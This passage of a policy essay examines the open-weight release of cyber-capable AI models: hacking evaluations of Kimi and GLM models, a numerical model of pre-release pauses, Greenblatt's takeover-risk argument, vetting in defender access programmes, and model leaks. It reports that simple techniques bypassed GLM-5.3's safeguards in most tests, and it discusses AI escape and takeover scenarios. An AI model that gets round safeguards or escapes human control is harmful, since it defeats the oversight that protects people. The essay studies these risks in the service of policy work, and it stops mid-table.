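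AISI updated its estimate on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, matched Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the gap was four or five months. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

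Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 only approximately at hacking. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one small network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are far too few to tell which model is better. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, which two newer OpenAI models had already done.

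Even if the gap stays the same, the danger grows, because open models keep reaching levels that only closed models had before. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. If organisations fix half of the remaining known flaws every 55 days, the pace described earlier, they would fix about 79% in four months and 93% in seven. A four-month gap would therefore leave about three times as many flaws open as a seven-month gap.

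The open model may also be cheaper when it is released. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

None of these figures apply to biological weapons. When Meta tested its closed model Muse Spark on biological tasks in April, the best open model scored higher, so Meta may have had no lead there.

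### The lead among open models is shorter

The open-closed gap is useful to a company considering publishing one of the most capable closed models, but most open releases don't involve such a model. A developer whose model would only be the best *open* one needs to know how soon another open model will match it, which took roughly one to three months in 2026.

| Model | Weights published in 2026 | Some of the test results |
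|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.AI) | June | Reached step 11 of "The Last Ones" on average |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Planned for 27 July at the latest | Reached step 17 on average, and completed the attack once in ten attempts |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI) | About the end of August | Completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios set by Irregular, a security company |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November | Matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks |

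Kimi K3 had an official evaluation before its weights were due. Moonshot offered the model online from 16 July, and UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment a week later, which they updated in August. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best closed models achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

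The gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the measure. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in "The Last Ones" once, about three months after two closed models first did so in April. But it averaged only 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. Under the trigger that Anterola and colleagues proposed, one success in ten is enough to call for a halt, though neither institute had the authority to order one.

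On 14 August, Z.AI announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of further tests because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models that are best at hacking.

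Later tests supported Z.AI's concern. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). GLM-5.3 also achieved the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, and 日本時事新聞 reported that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code (*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超*, 2026).

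Two weeks was enough for testing, but at the same pace of patching, organisations would fix only about 16% of the flaws they knew about at the start. Z.AI also announced in advance how long the pause would last, which made it more like a delay than a stop condition.

A pause on weights achieves even less if the hosted version helps anyone who asks. UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of UK AISI's hacking tasks. Moonshot could still have monitored and closed accounts during the weeks when each model was only available online, but a criminal willing to take that risk did not need the weights. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, so their comparison with Anthropic's own models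 deserves some caution. Their finding about GLM-5.3's safeguards is less surprising, since CAISI had already found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks.

### A pause in numbers

Suppose a new model would cause 10 units of harm and 12 units of benefit in each month that people can download it and have no equal to choose instead. Once an equal model is out, this one adds almost nothing to either total. If a rival publishes an equal model after G months, a pause of T months only counts until the rival's release, or for min(T, G) months. Compared with publishing at once, the pause gains

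(10 − 12) × min(T, G) + P

where P is the later harm that defenders prevent because of what they did during the pause. All the numbers are invented.

In the first column of the table below, the developer is well ahead and gives maintainers of important software early access to the hosted model. Their repairs reduce the harm after publication by 2 units a month for a year, so P is 24. In the other column, a rival is two weeks behind and nobody uses the time to prepare.

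| | Well ahead, with preparation | Barely ahead, without preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Months until a rival publishes an equal model (G) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Length of the pause in months (T) | 3 | 3 |
| Months that count | 3 | 0.5 |
| Harm avoided during the pause | 30 | 5 |
| Benefit forgone during the pause | 36 | 6 |
| Later harm prevented (P) | 24 | 0 |
| **Net gain** | **+18** | **−1** |

The developer that is well ahead should pause, even though its model does more good than harm in an ordinary month. The pause is worthwhile only because of preparation, without which it would lose 6 units. The developer that is barely ahead should publish, but waiting would lose very little. If a rival's model makes a pause useless, the public also loses little from the pause, because users can switch to the rival's model. But the company may lose a lot of business, which helps explain why companies find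 the argument about rivals so persuasive.

If the model caused 20 units of harm a month instead of 10, the pause in the last column would gain (20 − 12) × 0.5 = 4 units even without any preparation.

In practice the developer doesn't know when the rival will publish. Suppose one month and five months are equally likely. A three-month pause then gives defenders either one month or three to prepare, an average of two. If each month of preparation is still worth 8 units, the expected gain is −4 + 16 = 12. The developer can justify a pause without being sure of its lead, but defenders need to start work immediately because they may have only one month.

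P is the hardest part to estimate. It should include only work that would not have happened otherwise. If the developer published at once, defenders could download the model and start fixing flaws the same day, but attackers would start then too. Early access is therefore most valuable where an attack takes hours to prepare and a repair takes weeks.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the best evidence that P can be large. Fasano and colleagues write that its members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to similar models. But the people who fix these flaws have limited time. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) says that so many critical flaws were disclosed in October that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert thinks reports of overstretched response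 teams look like the system working. That may be so, but if the teams are already at their limit, another month of access to the model will produce more vulnerability reports than fixes.

The calculation also treats the rival's release date as fixed, although releasing a model can bring that date forward. Other developers can study published weights, copy the design, or use the model to train their own. A company that withholds a model well ahead of its rivals' may therefore delay their releases too. If the model is only level with theirs, they have little to learn from it.

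### Greenblatt's argument about safety research

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, asked whether it would be bad if somebody published the weights of a model as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had warned that the model might significantly help amateurs make biological and other weapons, and Greenblatt expected other companies to reach that level soon.

He answered that it would kill many people but might still do more good than harm. He estimated about 100,000 deaths a year on average, compared with a world where nobody publishes such models and closed ones have strong safeguards. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, which he put at somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% chance would give 30,000 deaths a year, so to reach his total, the chance would have to be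 about 0.33%, or there would have to be some chance of a much worse pandemic. He stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, partly because it depends on how many capable bioterrorists there are.

If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights were that large. If nothing else mattered, he would have considered these releases harmful.

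His conclusion changed because of the risk that much more powerful AI systems could escape human control and take over. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and put expected deaths from this and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce the danger by helping safety researchers outside the big companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion deaths. Openness would only have to reduce that figure by one part in 16,000 to save 100,000 lives, enough to offset one year of the deaths Greenblatt expected. If those deaths continued for ten years, the reduction would have to be one part in 1,600. Someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, or eight million people, would need a reduction of 1.25% for each year of deaths, which is much harder to believe. The argument therefore depends on accepting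 a very high risk from later systems. It also depends on the value of the additional research, which Greenblatt did not try to justify in full.

He did not campaign for such releases, and he called the deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thought a company that published a model with a reasonable chance of being this dangerous would be acting aggressively and alone, unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. But he also advised people who worry most about a takeover not to campaign against these releases, because open models are popular and the fight would lose them political support. He still wanted them to hold companies to their own safety policies.

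Greenblatt thought withholding weights would probably become important at higher levels of ability:

- **AI research:** the model makes progress in AI methods perhaps 1.5 times as fast.
- **Independence:** the model can copy itself, obtain resources and keep going without human help.
- **New weapons:** the model significantly speeds up research on biological weapons, beyond helping amateurs make known ones.

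He also objected to releases that would reveal important new training methods to competitors. He guessed that large companies and governments would mostly stop publishing weights by the time models were this capable, so he saw little need to campaign for them to stop. That guess now looks optimistic. In 2026, Moonshot published a model that performs like Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks, while Anthropic restricts access to Mythos.

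Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths is the difference between a world with such open models and a world without them. Once one is available, a second adds few deaths, but it also adds little to safety research, because researchers can already study the first. His argument therefore matters most for the first developer to reach a new level of capability. Greenblatt accepted that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. That developer could therefore pause publication and give those researchers white-box access, which would keep much of the benefit without giving attackers the weights.

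He also supported partial protections. He guessed that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability. Both would help no matter which company published first.

### How states could make a pause common

A government can make a pause more useful by requiring rivals to wait too. If the rival in the last column of the table also had to wait three months, and defenders used the time as they do in the other column, the pause would gain 18 units instead of losing 1.

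The government would need authority over the rival. Chinese companies released all four models in the table of open releases. An American or European law that stopped only domestic developers would not have delayed any of them, so a common pause on hacking ability would need China's participation.

Governments could fairly easily see whether countries were keeping such an agreement, because a company can't secretly publish a model for everyone to download, even if it trained the model in secret. Governments also have some of the tests they would need, since British and American officials have evaluated a Chinese model together and Japan has evaluated another. But by the time anyone noticed a violation, people would have copies, and the other governments could only punish the developer or end their own pause.

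States already have tools such as export controls, which require a company to get permission before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. On 16 October 2026 China issued a draft export catalogue that would cover some AI models but exempt hosted access, so a Chinese company could still sell foreigners the use of a model running on the company's own computers. A well-designed stop condition also distinguishes hosted access from weights.

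For open releases, the most important question about any such list is what counts as an export. If putting weights on a public website counts, a developer needs permission before publishing a listed model, and officials can make it wait. If only a transfer to a specific foreign customer counts, the developer can publish as before. A rule that covered uploads to foreign sites such as Hugging Face but not to Chinese sites would also achieve little, because foreigners could download the files from the Chinese sites.

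The catalogue is still a draft, so it is not binding. If it defined listed models by size or computing power, it would have the same weakness as the limit in the EU's AI Act. Officials might also refuse an export licence to protect a commercial advantage, or grant one to spread Chinese technology, without checking whether anyone had patched the flaws the model can find.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to send the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to most countries. It exempted published weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. Each stronger open release would therefore have loosened the control on closed models, much as it raises the baseline under a marginal-risk rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most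 of the framework, the department announced that it would withdraw it.

Without that framework, US export rules still generally exclude technology and software that anyone can freely obtain. They can restrict the chips that foreign developers use for training, which may slow the next model but doesn't affect existing ones. They can also restrict closed models. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, according to Martin. But by November, anyone abroad with enough hardware could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

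Congress could pass a law that covered publication directly, but the courts might strike it down. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that export limits on publishing encryption source code violated the right to free speech, although the court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case. A law on weights might be more likely to survive, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, which is hard to claim for a file of several hundred billion numbers. Its chances would be better still if it delayed only models that had failed a specified test, and only for a limited time.

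## Access criteria for defenders, researchers, customers and the public

A pause before publication achieves the most when defenders and researchers use the model in the meantime. The developer has to choose these people, and may mistakenly admit an attacker or turn away someone who would have fixed an important flaw.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general approach, in which people use an AI system without receiving a copy of it. The developer has to limit what people do with the system and prevent them from getting round those limits by modifying it or working out its design. Shevlane argued that this works best when the model runs in the cloud, because people can tamper with software on their own machines.

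Publishing the weights ends structured access, so if a developer plans to publish them, the admission criteria determine only who gets to use the model early. An applicant who is wrongly refused loses a few weeks or months of access, whereas if the model were staying closed, they would never get to use its full abilities.

### Six grounds for admission

A developer can ask an applicant for evidence on six points:

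- **Identity:** who the applicant is, usually shown with a passport or similar document and a live photograph.
- **Institution:** which company, university or agency stands behind the applicant.
- **Purpose:** what the applicant wants to do, and whether the owner of any system they plan to attack has agreed.
- **Competence:** whether the applicant has the skill to use the access well.
- **Security:** how well the applicant protects accounts and devices against theft.
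- **Accountability:** what the applicant would lose by breaking the rules, such as a contract or a professional licence.

Each access check stops different people. Identity checks deter criminals who fear arrest, but a spy may have a genuine passport and a real job at a security company. Security requirements matter even for people with good intentions, because somebody could steal their passwords. Competence is poor evidence of good intentions, since a skilled attacker can prove skill more easily than an honest beginner can. Competence is more useful for deciding who gets access first when places are limited.

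Stricter checks keep out more attackers but also turn away more honest people. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them are attackers. A basic check that catches 80% of attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants would admit 10 attackers and turn away about 500 honest people. A stricter check that catches 90% and wrongly rejects 40% would admit 5 attackers and turn away 3,980 honest people. The stricter check is worthwhile only if one attacker does more harm than about 700 honest users do good. That could easily be true of a model that helps people make pathogens but is less likely for one that finds ordinary software flaws, so a developer needs different checks for different kinds of access.

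### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 instead of releasing Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members could use the model to search for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

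In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools, so the programme's roughly 200 members were at most one in a thousand of them.

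In October Anthropic opened applications for a larger scheme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers of access, all to Anthropic's hosted models with some cyber safeguards relaxed.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Permitted work | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Authorised attacks on computer systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
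| Main proof | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also evidence of skill, such as a testing accreditation, credit for discovering a flaw, or a redacted test report | Also authority to test such systems, and an account of what the tier below prevents |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Applicants must also attest that they have certain security controls. For Defense Access, these include a second login step and replacing software login keys at least every seven days. The higher tiers add background checks, organisation-controlled devices, and limits on outgoing network traffic. An attestation is only the applicant's word, so an organisation that misunderstands its own security could pass.

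Anthropic prohibits some activity in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. By default it keeps records of what members do, and members need separate approval before using the access for clients. If an organisation that uses the API exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too.

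Glasswing members moved into the top tier and did not need new approval for current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every other applicant for that tier.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, in February 2026. From the start, it aimed at a larger group than Anthropic did. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria and automated checks for access, and thought it wrong to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

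OpenAI says the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, is open to adults with a paid account who pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, accepts applications only from organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models complete advanced hacking requests, such as getting past a login. A general model completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while the specialised model in the Red tier completed 95.0%. Blue users can still get help with tasks such as analysing malware, but they get almost no more help with the most dangerous work than users without Blue access.

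OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian version of the application form, includes legal terms in English that give OpenAI broad powers. Customers must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect that an outsider has used their login. If use of their login breaks the terms and harms somebody else, they must cover the resulting claims against OpenAI. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary to protect its services or business. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

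Neither company's cyber programme gives members the weights. Both are therefore useful examples for the early stages of an open release, but they don't cover how to vet people who need to inspect the model's internals.

### Fine-tuning services and biological tools

Thinking Machines vetted applicants when it launched Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service, in October 2025. It dropped the waiting list that December, and anyone can now sign up.

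Open sign-up makes sense for most of the models on Tinker, because their weights are already public and an attacker could fine-tune them elsewhere. It made less sense for Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, when Tinker offered the model before Thinking Machines published the weights. Tinker was then the only place where an outsider could try to train away the model's refusals. A developer in this position could let anyone prompt the model but require an identity check for fine-tuning, with a closer review if the training data concerned pathogens or hacking.

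Anthropic vets biologists separately from security staff. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists apply for advanced capabilities through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work doesn't relax the biology safeguards, so a contracted penetration tester can't use that approval to ask about viruses.

Under a smaller Anthropic scheme, scientists at research institutions, mainly biologists, can apply for up to $20,000 in free credits, which last six months. Applications go through a biosecurity assessment, and Anthropic describes its decisions as "final and binding".

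Google DeepMind sets stricter terms for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. It published the code in November 2024 but gives the weights only to researchers it approves, for non-commercial work, and forbids them to share the files. Commercial reasons probably matter as much as safety, since a sister company uses AlphaFold to design drugs.

Purpose is harder to check in biology than in computer security. A company can confirm that it hired somebody to attack its network, but a virus has no owner who could give permission. The closest substitute is the biosafety committee that many universities have, which reviews risky experiments before they begin. A developer could ask to see the committee's approval of the specific project, though the committee might know little about AI.

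### Criteria for five groups

The table lists these existing programmes in plain type and, in italics, proposals for the gaps they leave. White-box access for safety researchers comes from the Thinking Machines plan, which still lacks criteria for it.

| Group | Kind of access | Proof required | Conditions of use | Length | Grounds for revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security defenders | Hosted model with fewer refusals | Identity or business check, description of the work, security controls. Evidence of skill for Anthropic's offensive tiers | Only systems the user owns or has permission to test. Records kept by default | No fixed term. *Yearly renewal* | Breaking the rules, or false information in the application |
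| Safety researchers | *White-box access on the provider's machines* | *Named team, research plan, earlier work on open models* | *The provider checks results for dangerous details but can't block criticism* | *Six months, renewable* | *Copying the weights or leaving the agreed plan, after a hearing* |
| Government and independent evaluators | Early hosted access for officials under voluntary agreements. *The same for independent evaluators, plus fine-tuning* | For OpenAI's government tier, an approved public mission. *For independent evaluators, no financial stake in the release* | Defensive work only in OpenAI's government tier. *Freedom to publish a verdict* | Up to 30 days before trusted partners, under the June executive order. *Then until the release decision* | Work outside the approved mission. *Loss of independence or a security failure* |
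| Fine-tuning customers | Hosted fine-tuning | An account. *An identity check while the weights are closed* | The provider's usage policy, with monitoring | While the account is open | Misuse. *Attempts to hide harmful training data* |
| General public | Hosted model with normal safeguards | An account | The provider's usage policy | While the account is open. *Until a stop condition closes this step* | Misuse |

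Access should be granted for fixed terms more often than it is now. People change jobs, and a company that passed its security review in April may have new owners by December. Yearly renewal would catch some of these changes without anyone having to accuse a member of misconduct. Researchers are already used to renewing grants.

Independent evaluators need the strongest protection against losing access. If a developer can remove an evaluator for any reason, the evaluator has a motive to soften its findings just when a bad result should stop the release. The developer should be able to cut off access immediately after a security failure, but shouldn't be able to end the test because of a dispute about the results.

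### A university laboratory applies

A laboratory with a professor, an engineer and four doctoral students might want white-box access to an unpublished model to test whether its built-in protections survive fine-tuning. Anthropic's cyber programme accepts universities, but it would give them only a hosted model with relaxed safeguards. The programme's rules are still a reasonable starting point for assessing the laboratory's request.

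Identity and institution are easy to check. All six people show identity documents, and the university confirms that it employs or teaches them. The approval should cover only those six, because a university may have tens of thousands of account holders. Anthropic applies a similar rule in its upper tiers, where an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application.

The research plan should explain why ordinary prompts aren't enough. Here the students need to train the model and measure how its internal activity changes. They can do both while the model runs on the provider's machines, so they don't need a copy of the weights. If they had asked to download the weights, the developer should have offered access on the provider's machines instead.

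The laboratory could show its competence through published work on open-weight models. The certificates that security testers hold would be irrelevant. A new group without publications could first run its experiment on Inkling-Small, which costs little and would also reveal mistakes in the plan.

The application could fail on security. Students often work on their own laptops, and university networks have to be open to thousands of visitors. Under the standard for Anthropic's Red Team tier, the laboratory would need university-controlled devices, background checks and limits on outgoing traffic. Security is easier if the provider hosts the model, because the laboratory then needs six secure logins and a few dedicated computers. If the laboratory had its own copy of a model the size of Inkling 2 Small, it would have to guard about 1.2 terabytes of files against professional thieves.

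Nationality could be a bigger obstacle to access than any of this. More than half of new computer science doctorates in the United States go to students on temporary visas. If two of the four students are foreign, an order like the one that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's models in June 2026 would exclude both, even if the university had vetted them carefully.

Accountability depends on the contract. Under OpenAI's current terms, a customer accepts unlimited liability for misuse of its login, unless it is a government body that cannot legally do so. A state university might qualify for that exception, but a private one would have to accept a risk its lawyers would probably refuse. The contract could instead cap the liability and let the university discipline anyone who broke the rules.

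The developer should approve this application and give the students access for six months, without handing over the weights. It should also get their results before it decides whether to release the weights publicly. If the students remove the protections in an afternoon, the developer can no longer cite those protections as a reason for release.

Developers need a list of approved researchers before the model is ready. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says reviews now take longer. Thinking Machines planned about one week between putting Inkling 2 Small on Tinker and publishing its weights. With a two-week review, a laboratory that applied the day the model reached Tinker would still have been waiting when the weights came out.

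### LLaMA and the cost of sharing weights

Meta announced its first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights only to approved applicants from universities, governments, nonprofits and company laboratories. The weights leaked on 3 March, when somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum. After that, Meta could only ask websites to remove copies.

Meta may have vetted these people well, but every recipient got a complete copy of the weights, so one careless or dishonest person was enough to undo all its other access decisions. A developer could trace a leak by making tiny, unique changes to each recipient's weights. That might deter some people, but it wouldn't recover a model that had already leaked.

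Unauthorised users can get into hosted programmes too. Members of a private Discord group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, cites Bloomberg's report that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and information from an earlier leak to guess the model's online location. It was reportedly still using the model about two weeks later, though not for cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

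The outsiders came in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so better vetting of Glasswing's members would not have kept them out. The developer's staff and contractors therefore need to meet the same security standard as applicants. The group's two weeks of use also suggest that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its selection of members.

David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, called a leak nearly inevitable once thousands of people at the member companies had access. He also thought that China must already have got in, which is a guess. Simple arithmetic supports his first point. If 200 organisations each have 25 users, and each of those 5,000 people has an independent 0.1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99%. Limiting users per organisation reduces the number of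 breaches, but a programme this large will probably still have some.

Anthropic could close the route that the Discord group had used and, if it kept logs, find out what the group had asked for and warn the makers of any affected software, but Meta could do none of this after its leak. Hosting a model lets the provider end most breaches by cutting off access, which is a strong reason to give even trusted researchers hosted access instead of the weights. It doesn't recover an exploit that an intruder has already saved, and thieves could still steal the weights from the provider.

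### Does vetting favour large Western institutions?

The first Glasswing partners are good evidence for this objection. All eleven outside organisations were based in the United States, and most were among the largest companies in technology or finance. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power in the security industry, because access to their models has become a competitive advantage. A small security firm could lose customers to a rival simply because Anthropic had chosen that rival as a partner.

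Choosing large companies first was still reasonable, because when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, hundreds of millions of people get the repair, including people in countries with no member organisation. But this reasoning applies to widely used software, not to a hospital records system in Ghana made by a local company that hasn't been given access.

Anthropic's published criteria now give smaller applicants a clearer route. A testing firm without accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two testers with offensive security certificates, and can show a recent redacted contract or report, or a client reference. A two-person company in Nairobi could meet those conditions, but not in its first year. Independent researchers can't apply for the upper tiers at Anthropic or OpenAI, however good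 their record, though OpenAI notes that some individuals may have access as an exception.

Location can also count against an applicant directly. Anthropic considers the local legal environment and the risks that someone will divert the capabilities or that a government will compel access. These dangers are real, but an honest applicant can do nothing to reduce them.

In June 2026 the US government greatly widened the geographical divide in access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report from early that month that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among the new Glasswing members. Less than three weeks later, ENISA had lost access under the order on foreign nationals, while the American companies Dragos and Cisco still had theirs. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos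 still have access after US order*, concluded that the export rule, not merit, had decided who kept access.

Anthropic had switched off its two newest models for every customer to comply with a government order. More than 100 security experts asked the government in a letter to lift the order, arguing that it was dangerous to take the best defensive tools away without good reason (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). By 27 June the government had let Anthropic restore access for selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*).

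This episode is an example of the dependence on foreign providers that supporters of open weights warn about. Before publication, a developer could host the model with local partners in several countries. That would protect members from technical failures and some local orders, but an American company would still have to obey American export rules.

Organisations that can't pass the checks could also get help from one that has. Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, in which a vetted firm uses the model on a client's systems and hands over only the finished work, so Anthropic doesn't have to trust the client's security. Someone still has to pay the firm. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in Anthropic credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, and a similar fund could cover hospitals and local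 governments in poorer countries.

### Can a developer choose its own critics?

When a security team uses the model to find a flaw in its own software, the developer looks good, but a safety researcher may find a reason to stop the release. If the developer decides which researchers get access, it can favour people who ask easy questions, perhaps without meaning to.

Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 40% chance of finding a serious fault in a model. If the developer admits all five, the chance that at least one finds the fault is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. If it admits only one, the chance is 40%, or lower if the laboratories differ and the developer picks the least critical. In either case, the developer could truthfully say that outside researchers had tested the model.

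Technology companies have cut off critics before. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying that their method of collecting data broke its privacy rules. Evidence from AI access programmes is thinner. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that researchers said OpenAI's cyber programme had revoked their limited access. OpenAI may have had a good security reason. But unless a company publishes its reason for each removal and someone independent checks it, outsiders can't tell whether the company was taking a precaution or punishing a critic.

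An independent panel could make these decisions instead. The European Union's Digital Services Act already sets up a similar system for research on large online platforms. Researchers who want a platform's internal data apply to a national regulator, which checks their institution, independence, funding and data security against criteria in the law. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it doesn't choose the researchers. The regulator must hear from researchers before it ends their access.

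A panel for AI models would need people who understand both the research and the danger, and it would have to decide within days. No member should have a financial stake in the developer or its rivals. The developer could suspend a researcher immediately after a suspected theft, but the panel would have to confirm or reverse the suspension within, for example, ten working days. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over work like Project Glasswing, but in the October programme Anthropic makes the decisions itself, with help from the US government in the top tier.

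A panel that decides which researchers get access should also check that they get the same model the developer plans to publish, including its later versions. Otherwise the developer still controls what they see. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data with academics whom an independent body would help select. The data arrived late, and in 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its American users.

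A secure research facility could deal with that problem and the weak security of many universities. The US Census Bureau runs centres where approved researchers analyse confidential records, and its staff check the results before anyone takes them out. A university consortium or a government institute could keep a model's weights in a similar facility, on machines without an internet connection. Researchers would see the real weights, the developer couldn't quietly change the model or watch their work, and nobody could leave with a copy.

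The facility would also have to offer remote access, or it would mostly serve researchers in the country that built it. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which has funding from the US National Science Foundation, already lets researchers remotely examine the internal activity of large open models. Remote access to unpublished weights would need tighter controls, because someone could try to extract them a little at a time. A limit on outgoing data would help. With a limit of one gigabyte a month, a project would need 100 years to copy a 1.2-terabyte model, but could still easily export most tables, charts and short extracts.

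## What can be reversed after weights are published

A developer that finds a serious problem in a published model still has three options. It can switch off its own hosted service, which takes effect at once. It can delete the weights from download sites, which stops some new users but leaves every existing copy working. It can also withhold later versions, which keeps people from getting a better model but doesn't affect the current one.

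Hosted access is easy to control while only the developer has the weights. According to the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, OpenAI told staff in 2026 that it would limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers at the US government's request. Once weights are published, others can run the model too. When Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 in 2024, the hosting company OctoAI had already launched it. OctoAI tested the model for toxic output and published the results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

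### Three withdrawals

| Model | Who withdrew it and why | Time from release to removal | Copies afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face, after the author's bot had posted more than 30,000 messages on 4chan | Days | On the Internet Archive and file-sharing networks |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Microsoft, because the team had skipped a required safety test | Hours | On GitHub and Hugging Face |
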